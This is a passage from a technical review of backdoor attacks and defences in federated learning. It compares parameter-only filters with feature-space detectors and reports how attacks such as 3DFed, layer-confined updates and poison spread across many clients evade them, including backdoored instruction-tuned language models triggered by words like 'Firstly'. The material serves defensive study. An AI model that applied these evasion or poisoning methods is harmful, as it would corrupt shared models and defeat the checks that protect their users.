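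Wan and colleagues then ran whole training sessions with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Each round used 20 clients, always including four attackers, and the label skew was mild (β = 0.9). The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They include triggered images that already belong to the target class, so a model with no backdoor scores about 10%.

| Defence | Model replacement (oversized updates) | CerP (distance from honest updates kept small) | 3DFed |
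|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.7% | 10.0% | 97.3% |
| FLAME | 8.7% | 10.6% | 97.5% |
| RFLBAT | 9.3% | 10.4% | 92.0% |
| FoolsGold | 9.7% | 91.0% | 96.3% |

Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one, and RFLBAT clusters updates after projecting them to a few dimensions. All four defences stopped the oversized attack. Three of them also stopped CerP, so keeping malicious updates close to honest ones was not enough to get past them. The four defences did little or nothing against 3DFed, with one exception in a different test. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FLAME held 3DFed to an ASR of 1%, the level of a clean model.

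The filters also excluded more honest clients when they missed attackers. Multi-Krum excluded none of the 16 honest clients when it caught the oversized attack, but four per round (25%) when it missed 3DFed. FLAME excluded five (31%) when it caught all the attackers and nine (56%) when it caught almost none. These results are consistent with each filter removing a fixed number of clients every round, four for Multi-Krum and nine for FLAME, whose main group needs only 11 of the 20 clients. If so, each missed attacker means one more honest client is excluded.

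Wan and colleagues attribute the misses to the statistics these filters use, which they consider only loosely connected to whether an update contains a backdoor. This doesn't necessarily favour feature-space evidence. With DeepSight, which they describe as checking the consistency of neuron activations, the final ASR was still 98.9% for 3DFed and 99.9% for the oversized attack. Their own detector caught every 3DFed attacker on CIFAR-10 using the weights alone, so the parameters contained usable evidence that norms and cosines did not capture.

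### Changes confined to a few layers

One way to lose evidence is to average it with everything else. If $a$ and $b$ are two updates and $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the parts that belong to layer $\ell$, the cosine of the whole vectors is a weighted sum of the layers' own cosines:

$$\cos(a,b)=\sum_\ell \frac{\|a_\ell\|\,\|b_\ell\|}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}\,\cos(a_\ell,b_\ell).$$

Suppose an attacker copies an honest update and reverses one layer that holds 1% of the update's squared norm. The other layers contribute 0.99 to the cosine between the two updates and the reversed layer contributes −0.01, so the whole-vector cosine is 0.98. The reversed layer's own cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. The norm doesn't change, and the distance between the two updates is a fifth of their norm. If the honest update were the server's reference, FLTrust's formula would give the altered copy a trust score of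 0.98.

The change is even harder to see on a real server, which has no exact honest copy to compare with. If two honest updates have equal norms and a cosine of 0.3 in every layer, reversing the same layer in one of them lowers the whole-vector cosine from 0.300 to 0.294, while that layer's own cosine falls from 0.3 to −0.3. A server that examined each layer separately would have a much larger signal, but could use it only if honest clients seldom disagree so strongly in that layer.

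*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) reported that a backdoor attack's success depends on a small subset of a network's layers, and that leaving out even one of them makes the success rate low. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) argue in *FedSurrogate* that a filter that treats all layers alike therefore dilutes the malicious signal among millions of clean weights.

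However, an attack confined to too few layers can fail. Wan and colleagues restricted an attack to different parts of an 18-layer image network and measured the ASR with no defence in place. Attacking only the last layer gave an ASR of 9.9%, no higher than for a clean model. Also attacking one block of convolutional layers, which extract visual features, raised it to 12.4%. The ASR was 56.6% with two blocks, 91.5% with three, 96.2% with four, and 99.7% with the whole network.

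Wan and colleagues suggest that when the convolutional layers stay clean, a triggered image and its original produce nearly the same features, so the last layer cannot classify them differently. This result supports using feature-space evidence, because the attack worked only after it changed the layers that produce the features. In the linear example of the previous section, an attacker could hide a backdoor entirely in the step from features to score and leave the features unchanged, but that approach failed here. However, the test covers only one network and one type of attack, and it does not rule out a trigger that already stands out in a clean model's features. The change also might not show on clean probe images.

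In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) tested an attack that confined its changes to the layers that matter to the backdoor. To make the update's statistics look ordinary, the attack also limited the update's size, its deviation in direction and its visible concentration in those layers. Over a 200-round run, the attack success rate was 100% with no defence, 99.67% with Multi-Krum and 99.53% with AlignIns, a defence that checks the direction and signs of updates. FLAME reduced it to 32.84%, but FLAME also clips updates and adds noise, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from its filter.

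Subramanian and colleagues' defence, FedMAST, held the same attack to 1.53% without examining any activations. This result is more impressive because they had designed the attack specifically to evade FedMAST. The failure of the other filters is less surprising, since they rely on some of the same statistics that the attack kept normal.

### Honest clients that differ

A simple attack can also succeed if honest clients differ enough from one another. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences on six datasets. Seven of the defences examine only parameters, and the other two run the clients' models on data. There were 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, and 25 took part in each round.

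Ye and colleagues used the DBA attack, which divides the trigger among the malicious clients. They chose it because a defence that cannot stop such a simple attack is unlikely to stop a subtler one. They counted a defence as successful if it brought the ASR below 20% and reduced clean accuracy by no more than 3%.

Even the better filters failed under severe label skew (β = 0.1), though all three had succeeded in most of the milder settings. The ASR was 91.87% with FLAME and 93.45% with FreqFed, which converts updates to frequencies before clustering them. It was 96.3% with FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones.

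FLTrust did worse. The attack success rate was above 92% across the non-IID settings, and FLTrust typically caught only 45% to 55% of the malicious clients. Ye and colleagues found that a filter generally had to catch more than 95% of them to succeed. They attribute FLTrust's errors partly to honest clients whose data differ from the server's root set.

Ye and colleagues plotted the clients by their distances from one another, which FLAME uses to cluster them. When the clients had similar data, the honest ones formed a tight group and the malicious ones stood apart. Under severe label skew, the honest clients were so spread out that some lay near the malicious ones.

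The last layer is especially sensitive to label skew because its weights depend directly on which labels a client holds. FoolsGold flags clients whose updates are too similar, but label skew made the malicious clients differ from one another too, and the ASR exceeded 92%. FoolsGold worked well when the clients differed only in image noise or in the amount of data.

The defences began to fail at different points on different tasks. On CIFAR-10, FLAME failed once the skew was more severe than β = 0.4. On CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes but 4.5 times as many images and more variety, nearly every defence failed in nearly every setting. Defences also failed more often with larger networks. A filter's results on a small benchmark therefore give little indication of where it will fail on a harder one.

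When clients held unequal amounts of data, malicious updates moved closer to honest ones in the measurements that FLAME and FreqFed use, because the backdoor barely changes the update from a malicious client with few examples. Several defences also did better when the attack was stronger. With two classes per client, FLAME failed when malicious clients trained for one epoch and succeeded when they trained for three or more. Tests that use only aggressive attacks can therefore overstate how well a filter works.

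In the most extreme setting, each honest client held a single class, and the attackers put a wrong label on unusual images. Both groups were therefore attaching one label to a distinctive set of images, and the server could not tell whose label was wrong. Only FoolsGold succeeded, because the malicious clients had drawn their images from the same source and sent similar updates. Ye and colleagues expect that an attacker could easily remove this weakness. FLDetector relies on malicious clients behaving less predictably than honest ones, but in this setting they behaved more predictably.

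Defences that run the models also performed poorly under label skew. CrowdGuard and FLShield have other clients test each model on their own data. CrowdGuard compares the activations of hidden layers, and the ASR against it exceeded 90% under both label skew and unequal amounts of data. FLShield compares losses for each class, and the ASR against it exceeded 93% under severe label skew. Ye and colleagues explain that an honest model trained mostly on one class tends to predict that class too often, much as a backdoored model favours the attacker's label. But FLShield, FLAME and FreqFed were the three best defences in the study, and Ye and colleagues recommend them where the skew is mild.

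#### Clients whose images look different

Ye and colleagues found that feature skew had little effect on the defences, but they tested only two simple forms of it, added noise and differences in handwriting. In *DoBlock* (AAAI-26), Tan, Li and colleagues examined a stronger form called domain skew, in which clients hold images of the same classes from visually different sources. One dataset, Digits, combines two collections of handwritten digits with photographed house numbers and synthetic digits. The other, PACS, combines photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object.

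Tan and colleagues divided 20 clients equally among the four sources and made 40% of the clients in each source malicious. The attack, a fixed pixel trigger, began halfway through 200 rounds. On Digits, the average ASR was 98.6% with Multi-Krum, 95.9% with FLAME and 62.3% with AlignIns. Clean accuracy fell from 82.0% with no defence to 77.4% with Multi-Krum, 76.2% with FLAME and 58.0% with AlignIns.

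The results on PACS show where accuracy was lost.

| Defence | Clean accuracy on photographs | Clean accuracy on sketches | Average ASR over the four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 96.0% | 68.9% | 48.2% |
| AlignIns | 90.8% | 56.0% | 42.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.4% | 52.6% | 100% |
| FLAME | 99.7% | 41.7% | 100% |

With FLAME, the model became almost perfect on photographs but lost more than half its accuracy on sketches. The undefended model still scored 88.9% on sketches under the same attack, so the attack alone cannot explain the loss. FLAME's added noise cannot explain it either, because noise would hardly improve accuracy on photographs, and Multi-Krum, which adds no noise, produced the same pattern. Most likely, the filters treated honest sketch clients as outliers while accepting malicious clients from other sources. This evidence is indirect,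 because Tan and colleagues measured accuracy and ASR, not how many clients the filters excluded.

In their Digits experiment, the model trained with FLTrust had an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of only 11.9%, about what it would score by giving the same answer to every image. A server would notice at once that the model was ruined, so this result is not an example of a hidden backdoor.

The study doesn't isolate domain skew, because the clients also had moderate label skew (β = 0.5) and the share of attackers was high (40%). Domain skew makes parameter-only filtering unreliable, but it doesn't make every filter fail every time, and the outcome also varied with the attack. Against DBA, FLAME held the ASR to 7.0% on PACS but let it reach 94.3% on Digits, while a defence that combines several distance measures let it reach 99.9% on PACS but held it to 1.4% on Digits.

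Tan and colleagues' own defense, DoBlock, does not use filtering. Each client keeps its classifier private and shares only a small module that adapts the style of images, so a malicious client has no shared classifier to corrupt. The average ASR stayed below 2.5% on both datasets. Because clients no longer train one common model in the usual sense, DoBlock is more an alternative to the systems discussed here than a repair for their filters.

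### Late training, when updates shrink

Updates usually become smaller as a model approaches its final state. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, argue that honest and malicious updates then become indistinguishable, which they call "late-stage failure". Their model treats each honest update as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights. The expected squared distance between two honest updates is $2d\sigma^2$. If an attacker sends an unrelated update of typical honest length, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, its expected squared distance from an honest update is

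$$d\sigma^2+d\sigma^2=2d\sigma^2 ,$$

exactly the same. Krum, which ranks clients by such distances, has nothing to go on.

The filter loses information when honest updates no longer share a direction. Shrinking alone does not produce this result. If every update became ten times shorter, the cosines would stay the same and the distances would all shrink by the same factor, so Krum would rank the clients as before.

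To see this, suppose an honest update has a part of length $g$ that all honest clients share and an individual part of length $s$ that is unrelated from client to client. The typical cosine between two honest updates is then

$$\frac{g^2}{g^2+s^2}.$$

Early in training, when the shared part of each honest update has size $g=1$ and the individual part has size $s=0.5$, the cosine between two honest updates is 0.8. If $g$ later falls to 0.05 while $s$ stays at 0.5, the cosine falls to about 0.01. Honest updates are then almost at right angles to one another, so a malicious update at right angles to all of them looks normal.

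The argument also assumes that an attacker can plant or maintain a backdoor with an update whose norm is no larger than an honest one's. The theory of small backdoors makes this plausible, but Che and colleagues don't prove it.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a small network and ten clients, two of them malicious. Multi-Krum worked for about 20 rounds and then lost its effect. Over rounds 21 to 50, the average attack success rate was 41.97% with Multi-Krum, compared with 47.12% with no defence and 50.84% with FLTrust. Taking the median of each weight did somewhat better, at 34.82%. In two-dimensional plots, the malicious clients were separate from the honest ones at round 5 but mixed in with them by round 45.

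This is weak evidence about backdoors, because the attack had no trigger. The malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats, and the ASR measured how often the shared model made that mistake. Even a clean model mistakes some dogs for cats, especially if its overall accuracy is about 60%. The comparison includes no run without attackers to show how often this happens. On a set of medical images, the same kind of attack reached an ASR of only 9.47% without a defence and 9.44% with Multi-Krum.

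Che and colleagues ran one test with a real trigger, a three-by-three-pixel patch. Averaged over rounds 31 to 80, the attack success rate (ASR) was 23.43% with no defence, 20.27% with a trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values of each weight, and 23.01% with FoolsGold. The filters barely helped, but the attack was weak even without a defence, and the averages don't compare early rounds with late ones. To show that the filters fail late in training, an experiment would have to start the same backdoor attack at several points in training and measure both the ASR and the overlap between updates each time.

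In late rounds, Secure-CHG also uses each client's training loss as evidence, and it reduced the ASR to 9.38% in the trigger test. The premise is that malicious clients' losses stay high because their poisoned examples conflict with the main task. But clients report their own losses, so an attacker who fully controls a client could report a low one.

### Poison spread over many clients

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied a setting where every client is honest, but many have unknowingly collected poisoned examples from public or crowd-sourced data. The standard threat model instead assumes that a minority of clients are malicious and the rest have clean data. Their task was instruction tuning, which trains a language model on requests paired with suitable answers.

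The experiments used ten clients with similar data and two models, Vicuna and Llama 2, each with about seven billion weights. For 100 rounds, the clients trained and shared only small add-on modules, a common way to save memory and communication. One trigger was an ordinary word, "Firstly", and the other used rare letter combinations.

When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread across the clients, the attack success rate ranged from 92.8% to 99.5%, depending on the model, the question set and the trigger. With 2% poisoned, it still exceeded 70%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly as more of the data was poisoned.

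Zhao and colleagues explain this as a weak signal that survives averaging. Suppose each client's update contains the same backdoor part, of length 0.1, and an individual part of length 1 that is unrelated from client to client. In any single update, the individual part is ten times as long as the backdoor part, so no single client stands out. When the server averages 100 such updates, the backdoor part keeps its length, but the individual parts largely cancel, leaving a length of about $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. The backdoor is then as strong as the remaining noise.

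To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues compared the strength of the global update along the estimated backdoor direction with its strength in all other directions. The ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined. They attribute the decline to the model having learned the backdoor, after which triggered examples cause little error, so the affected clients' updates resemble clean ones. A filter that misses the backdoor in the early rounds may therefore find little to detect later, even though the backdoor is still in the model. A server could not use this measurement as a defence, because estimating the direction requires knowing which clients are affected.

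While fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Both became ineffective once affected clients outnumbered clean ones. With FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before taking a robust average such as the median, the ASR rose even while clean clients were in the majority.

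Krum and FreqFed look for updates that differ from those of most clients, but here most clients carry the backdoor. Comparing activations would not solve this problem if the server still used the majority as its standard, because most of the models would show the same shift. The server could avoid the majority assumption by using its own clean reference, as in FLTrust, but comparing whole updates with it by cosine similarity would still work poorly, because a small backdoor component barely changes an update's direction.

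### When parameter-only filtering is enough

Parameter-only filters work well against attacks that clearly change the statistics they measure. In Wan and colleagues' tests, Multi-Krum caught every oversized update on all three image datasets and excluded no honest clients. But on CIFAR-100, FLDetector missed the same oversized attack completely, with an ASR of 100%, because it checks each client's consistency over time and not its distance from the others.

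Similar client data can also help a parameter-only filter. When Wan and colleagues made the clients' data nearly IID (β = 10), FLAME caught all the 3DFed attackers on CIFAR-10 and reduced the ASR to 9.7%, though it still excluded 31% of honest clients. With β at 0.9 or below, it caught almost none of the attackers. Against Multi-Krum, 3DFed reached an ASR of 98.5% even in the nearly IID setting.

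Where a parameter-only filter is sufficient, it can also be much faster. In Wan and colleagues' timings, the server needed 3.9 seconds per round with FLAME, compared with 2.1 seconds for plain averaging and 101.7 seconds for DeepSight. Multi-Krum, which is also parameter-only, took 28.9 seconds, so running time depends on the calculation as well as on the kind of evidence.

| Condition | Statistic that fails | Measured result |
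|---|---|---|
| Updates within honest bounds | Norms, distances and pairwise cosines | 3DFed on CIFAR-10: ASR of 97.3% with Multi-Krum and 97.5% with FLAME (Wan and colleagues) |
| Changes in a few layers | Whole-vector distance and direction | ASR of 99.67% with Multi-Krum and 99.53% with AlignIns (Subramanian and colleagues) |
| Severe label skew | Clustering of updates by cosine distance | ASR of 91.87% with FLAME at β = 0.1 (Ye and colleagues) |
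| Domain skew | Distance from the main group of clients | ASR of 100% with FLAME on PACS, and accuracy on sketches down from 88.9% to 41.7% (Tan and colleagues) |
| Late training | Distances between shrinking updates | Label flipping in rounds 21 to 50: ASR of 41.97% with Multi-Krum and 47.12% undefended (Che and colleagues) |
| Poison held by most clients | Distance from the majority | Krum and FreqFed keep the ASR near zero only while clean clients are in the majority (Zhao and colleagues) |

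## Experiments with detectors that read features alone

Some defences judge a client only by how its model responds to test inputs, ignoring the size and direction of its update. Some of these detectors compare hidden activations, while others compare only outputs. In theory, a backdoor is guaranteed to change the model's responses only to triggered inputs, which the defender normally lacks. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the backdoors attackers train in practice also detectably change responses to other inputs.

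### Comparing hidden activations

In Wang and colleagues' 2025 journal version of FLARE, the server trains the initial global model on its ten clean probe images, which makes honest clients' models more likely to respond similarly to them. In every round, the server compares the 128 penultimate-layer activations that each client's model produces for each image.

To compare two clients, the server uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far two samples are from sharing a distribution. It relies on a kernel $k(a,b)$, a similarity score. FLARE uses a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 when two vectors coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from one distribution and $b$ and $b'$ from the other,

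$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b).$$

FLARE estimates these three averages from the recorded activations. Suppose vectors from the same model have an average similarity of 0.8, for both models. If vectors from different models are just as similar, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0. If their average similarity is only 0.5, the result is 0.6. MMD requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions, which is useful with ten vectors in 128 dimensions. But it ignores which vector came from which image, so two models that produced the same ten vectors for different images would look identical.

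The server turns the distances into trust weights by counting neighbours. For each client, it lists the nearest half of the clients. If client $i$ appears on $c_i$ of these lists, its weight is

$$S_i=\frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}},$$

and the server multiplies the client's update by this weight before adding it to the model.

Counting neighbours protects against attackers who send nearly identical models, whose tiny distances to one another would lower their average distance. Suppose four of ten clients do this and the six honest clients are closer to one another than to the attackers. Each attacker appears only on the lists of the other three attackers, while each honest client appears on about six lists. An honest client on six lists gets $e^3$, or about 20, times an attacker's weight. The same exponential also penalises honest clients with unusual features, because a client on three fewer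 lists than another gets only about a twentieth of its weight.

In the main tests, ten clients with similar data trained for 20 rounds. One was malicious and kept its update close to the honest average. The triggers were semantic features, such as stripes on clothing. One version of the attack targeted Krum, and another targeted a defence that takes the median of each weight. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and Kather (microscope images of colorectal tissue). The table gives the ASR.

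| Dataset and target of the attack | No defence | Krum | FLTrust | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum | 8.3% | 98.3% | 40.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 26.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kather, Krum | 41.6% | 86.7% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 58.3% | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 56.7% | 96.7% | 20.3% | 0% |
| Kather, median | 91.7% | 51.6% | 7.2% | 0% |

FLARE stopped the attack in every case, but each percentage may be based on only 60 rounds. Every ASR for Krum and for no defence is a multiple of one sixtieth, which is what three runs of 20 rounds would give if each round counted as a single success or failure. In that case, 0% means no success in 60 rounds, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

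Wang and colleagues don't report how often FLARE penalised honest clients, but clean accuracy without an attack gives some indication. On CIFAR-10 it was 67.0% with FLARE and 69.6% with plain averaging. On the other two datasets the difference was less than one percentage point.

FLARE also worked on tabular census data, where the attacker tried to change the predicted income of chosen people. The model gave the attacker's label a probability above one half in 12 of 20 rounds without FLARE, and in none with it. The object detection test is closer to a demonstration, since the evidence is four pictures of civilian cars that the protected model labelled correctly.

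#### Reading every layer on the clients' own data

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, object that FLARE examines only one layer, so an attacker could keep that layer ordinary and use the others. They also doubt that a server would have suitable probe data. CrowdGuard instead examines every layer and has the clients do the testing:

1. The server sends all the local models to every client. They run only inside trusted execution environments, the sealed areas of a processor, so no client can read another's model.
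2. The sealed program runs the global model and each local model on the client's own data and records the output of every layer.
3. For each image and layer, the program measures how far each local model's output has moved from the global model's. It does this once with Euclidean distance and once with cosine distance, and divides the result by the distance for the client's own model. It then exaggerates large differences by turning a ratio $r$ into $(r-1)^2$, with a minus sign if $r$ is below 1. A ratio of 1.1 scores 0.01 and a ratio of 2 scores 1.
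4. The program averages the scores within each class and uses principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to one number.
5. Statistical tests check whether the numbers above the median are spread differently from those below it. If they are, the program splits the models into two groups, rejects the smaller one and repeats the tests on the rest.
6. Each client votes on every model. The server sorts the ballots into two groups, discards the smaller group and adopts the most common ballot in the larger one.

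The vote is necessary because a malicious client can give its own sealed program false data and so produce a false ballot. The hardware keeps the models confidential but does not prevent this.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The attackers kept their weights close to the global model. Rieger and colleagues then changed one condition at a time, including the type of trigger, the share of poisoned data and the skew between clients. CrowdGuard caught every malicious model and rejected no benign one, even when ten clients each held data from a different single class and four of them were malicious. The only exception was the first round of training from random weights, when CrowdGuard could not separate malicious models from benign ones, but the backdoor also failed to take hold in that round.

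The clients' data gave CrowdGuard a more varied probe than FLARE's ten images, but hardly any triggers. An honest client could own a picture that contains a natural trigger, such as a car in front of a vertically striped wall, but CIFAR-10 has only 12 pictures with that trigger. CrowdGuard also caught attacks with an added pixel pattern, which no honest client's data would contain. It must therefore have detected changes in how the malicious models processed ordinary images.

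Much of this evidence comes from individual rounds. When Rieger and colleagues compared CrowdGuard with other defences, for example, they measured one round, after which the attack success rate was 80% with no defence and 0% with CrowdGuard. This shows that the poisoned and benign models were separable at that point, but an attacker in a long training session gets many more attempts.

### Comparing outputs

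A model's outputs on clean inputs may still reveal a backdoor, even though the attacker has to keep them correct, because a correct label leaves most of the output undetermined. For example, two models can both classify an image as a dog while one assigns a much higher probability to "cat" than the other does.

In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the server runs each client's model on 100 clean test inputs from every class and measures the cosine distance between the model's outputs for every pair of inputs. These distances form a representational dissimilarity matrix, which shows which inputs produce similar outputs. With ten classes, the matrix covers 499,500 distinct pairs.

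The server compares two clients by the Pearson distance between their matrices, which is one minus their correlation. As an invented example, take two pictures of dogs and one of a cat:

| Client | First dog and second dog | First dog and cat | Second dog and cat | Pearson distance from client A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

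Clients A and B group the pictures in the same way, though their distances differ. Client C treats the second dog more like the cat, so its matrix has a different pattern. Because correlation ignores overall scale, a client whose distances were all half as large as A's would have a Pearson distance of zero from A. Unlike MMD, this comparison depends on which output belongs to which input.

The server identifies outliers by computing each client's local outlier factor, which compares how densely other clients surround the client's neighbours with how densely they surround the client itself. The factor is close to 1 inside a tight group and higher for an isolated client. The server removes clients above a threshold, typically 1.5, and recalculates the factors for the rest, because several attackers near one another can make each other look less isolated.

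Zhang and colleagues tested this on three image datasets and two text datasets, with ten clients. They varied the share of attackers from 0% to 40% and launched the attack in round 10, 20 or 30. When the clients had similar data, the detector flagged an average of 1.4% of honest clients and missed no malicious ones. With mild label skew (β = 0.9), it flagged 1.6% of honest clients and missed 0.6% of malicious ones. A detector that examined the updates with a trained neural network flagged 23% of honest clients in the first setting and 25% in the second.

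In a harder test, four of the ten clients attacked in every round after an initial clean period. The ASR stayed below 3% on images and below 5% on text. Clean accuracy was usually close to that of plain averaging, but in one Fashion-MNIST test with a logo trigger and mild label skew, it was 81.7%, compared with 86.7% for plain averaging.

The image attacks were fairly strong, which probably made them easier to detect. The malicious clients poisoned a fifth of their images and trained for twice as many passes as honest clients. However, the detector also made no errors in a test where the attacker kept its weight update close to honest ones. At least in that case, it could identify the attacker from the outputs on clean images.

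### Probing with artificial inputs

A defender can also probe models with unrealistic data. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, Pan and Tang (2026) study networks without a central server, where each node averages its model with its neighbours' models. In their method, active auditing, some nodes test their neighbours' models before including them in the average. The tests use three scores, two based on outputs and one on hidden activations.

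**Confidence on artificial inputs.** The auditor runs the model on noise and checkerboards, or on random, repeated or alternating words if the task involves text. For each input, it combines the highest class probability $p_{\max}$ with the entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model is certain and $\log K$ when it gives all $K$ classes the same probability:

$$p_{\max}\left(1-\frac{H}{\log K}\right).$$

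The score is the highest value over all the artificial inputs. With five classes, a model that gives each class 20% scores 0, and a model that gives one class 90% and the other four 2.5% each scores 0.64.

Pan and Tang expect honest models to make low-confidence predictions on noise, whereas a backdoor may push unusual inputs toward the attacker's label. Their argument about honest models assumes that activations average to zero. That assumption fails for a layer of ReLU units, which never output negative values, so an honest model may also make confident predictions on noise.

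**Stability under internal noise.** An attacker could train the model to make uncertain predictions on noise. Pan and Tang argue that such a model would need an abrupt boundary around clean inputs. The auditor therefore adds small random disturbances to the model's internal features for a fixed input and measures how much the output probabilities change. The auditor computes this score from the outputs alone, but needs access to the model's internals to add the disturbances.

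**Concentration of hidden activations.** Here the auditor uses 16 clean examples and asks whether a few units dominate a layer. It computes the kurtosis of the layer's activations $z_1,\dots,z_d$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{(z_k-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}.$$

The kurtosis of ten units' activations is 1 if five are 1 and five are 0, and 8.1 if one is 1 and nine are 0.

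Pan and Tang argue mathematically that this score should detect a backdoor without using the trigger. If the trigger only slightly changes the features that enter a layer, some of the layer's weights must be large to turn that change into a different label. These large weights should also produce large activations on clean inputs.

The proof requires the clean examples to vary in every direction of the feature space, including the one the trigger uses. Sixteen feature vectors span at most 16 dimensions, so they cannot meet this condition in a layer with hundreds of input features. The proof also fails in the linear example from the theory section, where clean inputs have no component along the trigger's direction. High kurtosis may still be a useful warning sign, but the proof does not guarantee that it is.

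The auditor measures how far each of a neighbour's three scores is from the median across the neighbours it tested. It adds the three deviations, converts the sum into a trust score that it updates over time, and excludes neighbours whose trust score is too low.

The tests used 20 nodes, only four of them auditors, and attacks that kept malicious models close to honest ones in distance or direction. The table gives the results when 30% of the nodes were malicious. In a scale-free network, a few nodes have many links, while in a random-regular network all nodes have the same number.

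| Task and network | ASR, plain averaging | ASR, FLAME | ASR, active auditing | Clean accuracy, FLAME | Clean accuracy, active auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, scale-free | 59.9% | 9.9% | 4.1% | 73.7% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs, random-regular | 72.6% | 13.7% | 5.0% | 72.8% | 85.7% |
| Medical text, scale-free | 59.4% | 12.1% | 9.9% | 62.1% | 70.7% |
| Medical text, random-regular | 75.4% | 7.1% | 19.3% | 62.3% | 68.8% |

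Active auditing preserved more accuracy than FLAME in all four cases, but FLAME had the lower ASR on medical text in the random-regular network. Each figure averages three runs, and some results varied widely. For example, the 9.9% for active auditing on medical text has a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points.

When Pan and Tang placed the auditors at random in the scale-free network, the ASR on medical text rose from 9.9% to 28.8%, even though they used the same scores. Pan and Tang also tested all three scores together, so their comparison doesn't show whether hidden activations improved detection beyond what the outputs achieved alone.

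The image probes may also have had an advantage because the trigger was a small, very bright patch. The artificial images contained extreme brightness throughout, so they may have partly activated the backdoor. A backdoor with a trigger made of ordinary image content might respond much less to noise and checkerboards.

### When the majority is a poor standard

Honest clients with unusual data can mislead these detectors too. For example, a client that trains mostly on cats may give cat-like outputs for other animals, which shortens the distances between those animals in its dissimilarity matrix.

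FLARE's probe is particularly vulnerable to label skew because all ten of its images come from one class. If every client held two of ten classes, only about a fifth of clients would have trained on the probe class, and those clients might then be the outliers.

Wang and colleagues' non-IID test does not examine this situation, because each of their ten clients held at least eight of the ten classes in Fashion-MNIST. ASR under FLARE rose from zero to 1.6% for one attack and 5.0% for the other, while ASR under the parameter-only filters tested ranged from 13.3% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues' label skew was also mild. In a related attack, in which malicious clients relabelled 1s as 7s, their detector flagged 2.5% of honest clients under skew and none when the clients had similar data.

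CrowdGuard made no errors when Rieger and colleagues tested it under extreme skew, but it failed under label skew in Ye and colleagues' full training sessions. The studies used different attacks and numbers of clients, so both results can be correct. CrowdGuard's perfect detection evidently depended on conditions missing from Ye and colleagues' sessions.

Most of the clients selected in a round can also be malicious by chance. FLARE began to fail when about 30% of clients were malicious, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the random selection of ten of the 50 clients in each round. If 15 of the 50 are malicious, more than half of those selected will be malicious in about 3% of rounds, which gives about a 46% chance of this happening at least once in 20 rounds.

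### Attackers who keep their features ordinary

An attacker who knows the server compares features can try to keep its model's features ordinary on clean inputs. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who kept the average activations for each class close to those of honest models. With no defence, the global model gave the attacker's label a confidence above 0.9. With FLARE, the confidence stayed below 0.1 and the attack success rate was zero. FLARE gave the malicious client more than average trust in rounds 3 and 18, but the attack still failed in those rounds.

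Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to evade FLARE and plant a working backdoor at the same time. The test supports this for one attacker among ten clients. However, the attacker matched only average activations, and the MMD that FLARE measures also responds to differences in their spread.

Rieger and colleagues tested CrowdGuard against two adaptive attacks. One kept the malicious model's weights close to the global model's, and the other imitated the layer outputs of an honest model that the attacker had trained. CrowdGuard caught both, and the imitation of layer outputs was easier to detect. Rieger and colleagues explain that the attacker cannot adapt to other clients' data without seeing it. This protection should be weaker when clients have similar data, because the attacker's own images are then a good substitute for the other clients' images.

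Active auditing also relies on secrecy. Pan and Tang argue that an attacker cannot prepare for probes that only the auditor knows. But secrecy hides only the particular inputs, so an attacker who knows the general method could prepare for checkerboards or noise as a class. Their experiments don't test this, because they use attacks designed to evade filters based on distance and direction.

Zhang and colleagues also argue, without testing it, that an attacker who behaves enough like an honest client to escape detection should have a negligible effect on the global model. The linear example shows that this is not always true. The experiments show only that no tested attack both escaped detection and had more than a negligible effect.

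Feature-space evidence can also be weaker than parameter evidence. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, a 2025 audit of centrally trained models, Xu and colleagues found that parameter inspection exposed backdoors that were hard to see in feature space.

### Probe data, access and computing time

Feature-space detectors need inputs on which to run the models, access to each model and time for the extra calculations.

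| Detector | Probe data | Where the models run | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
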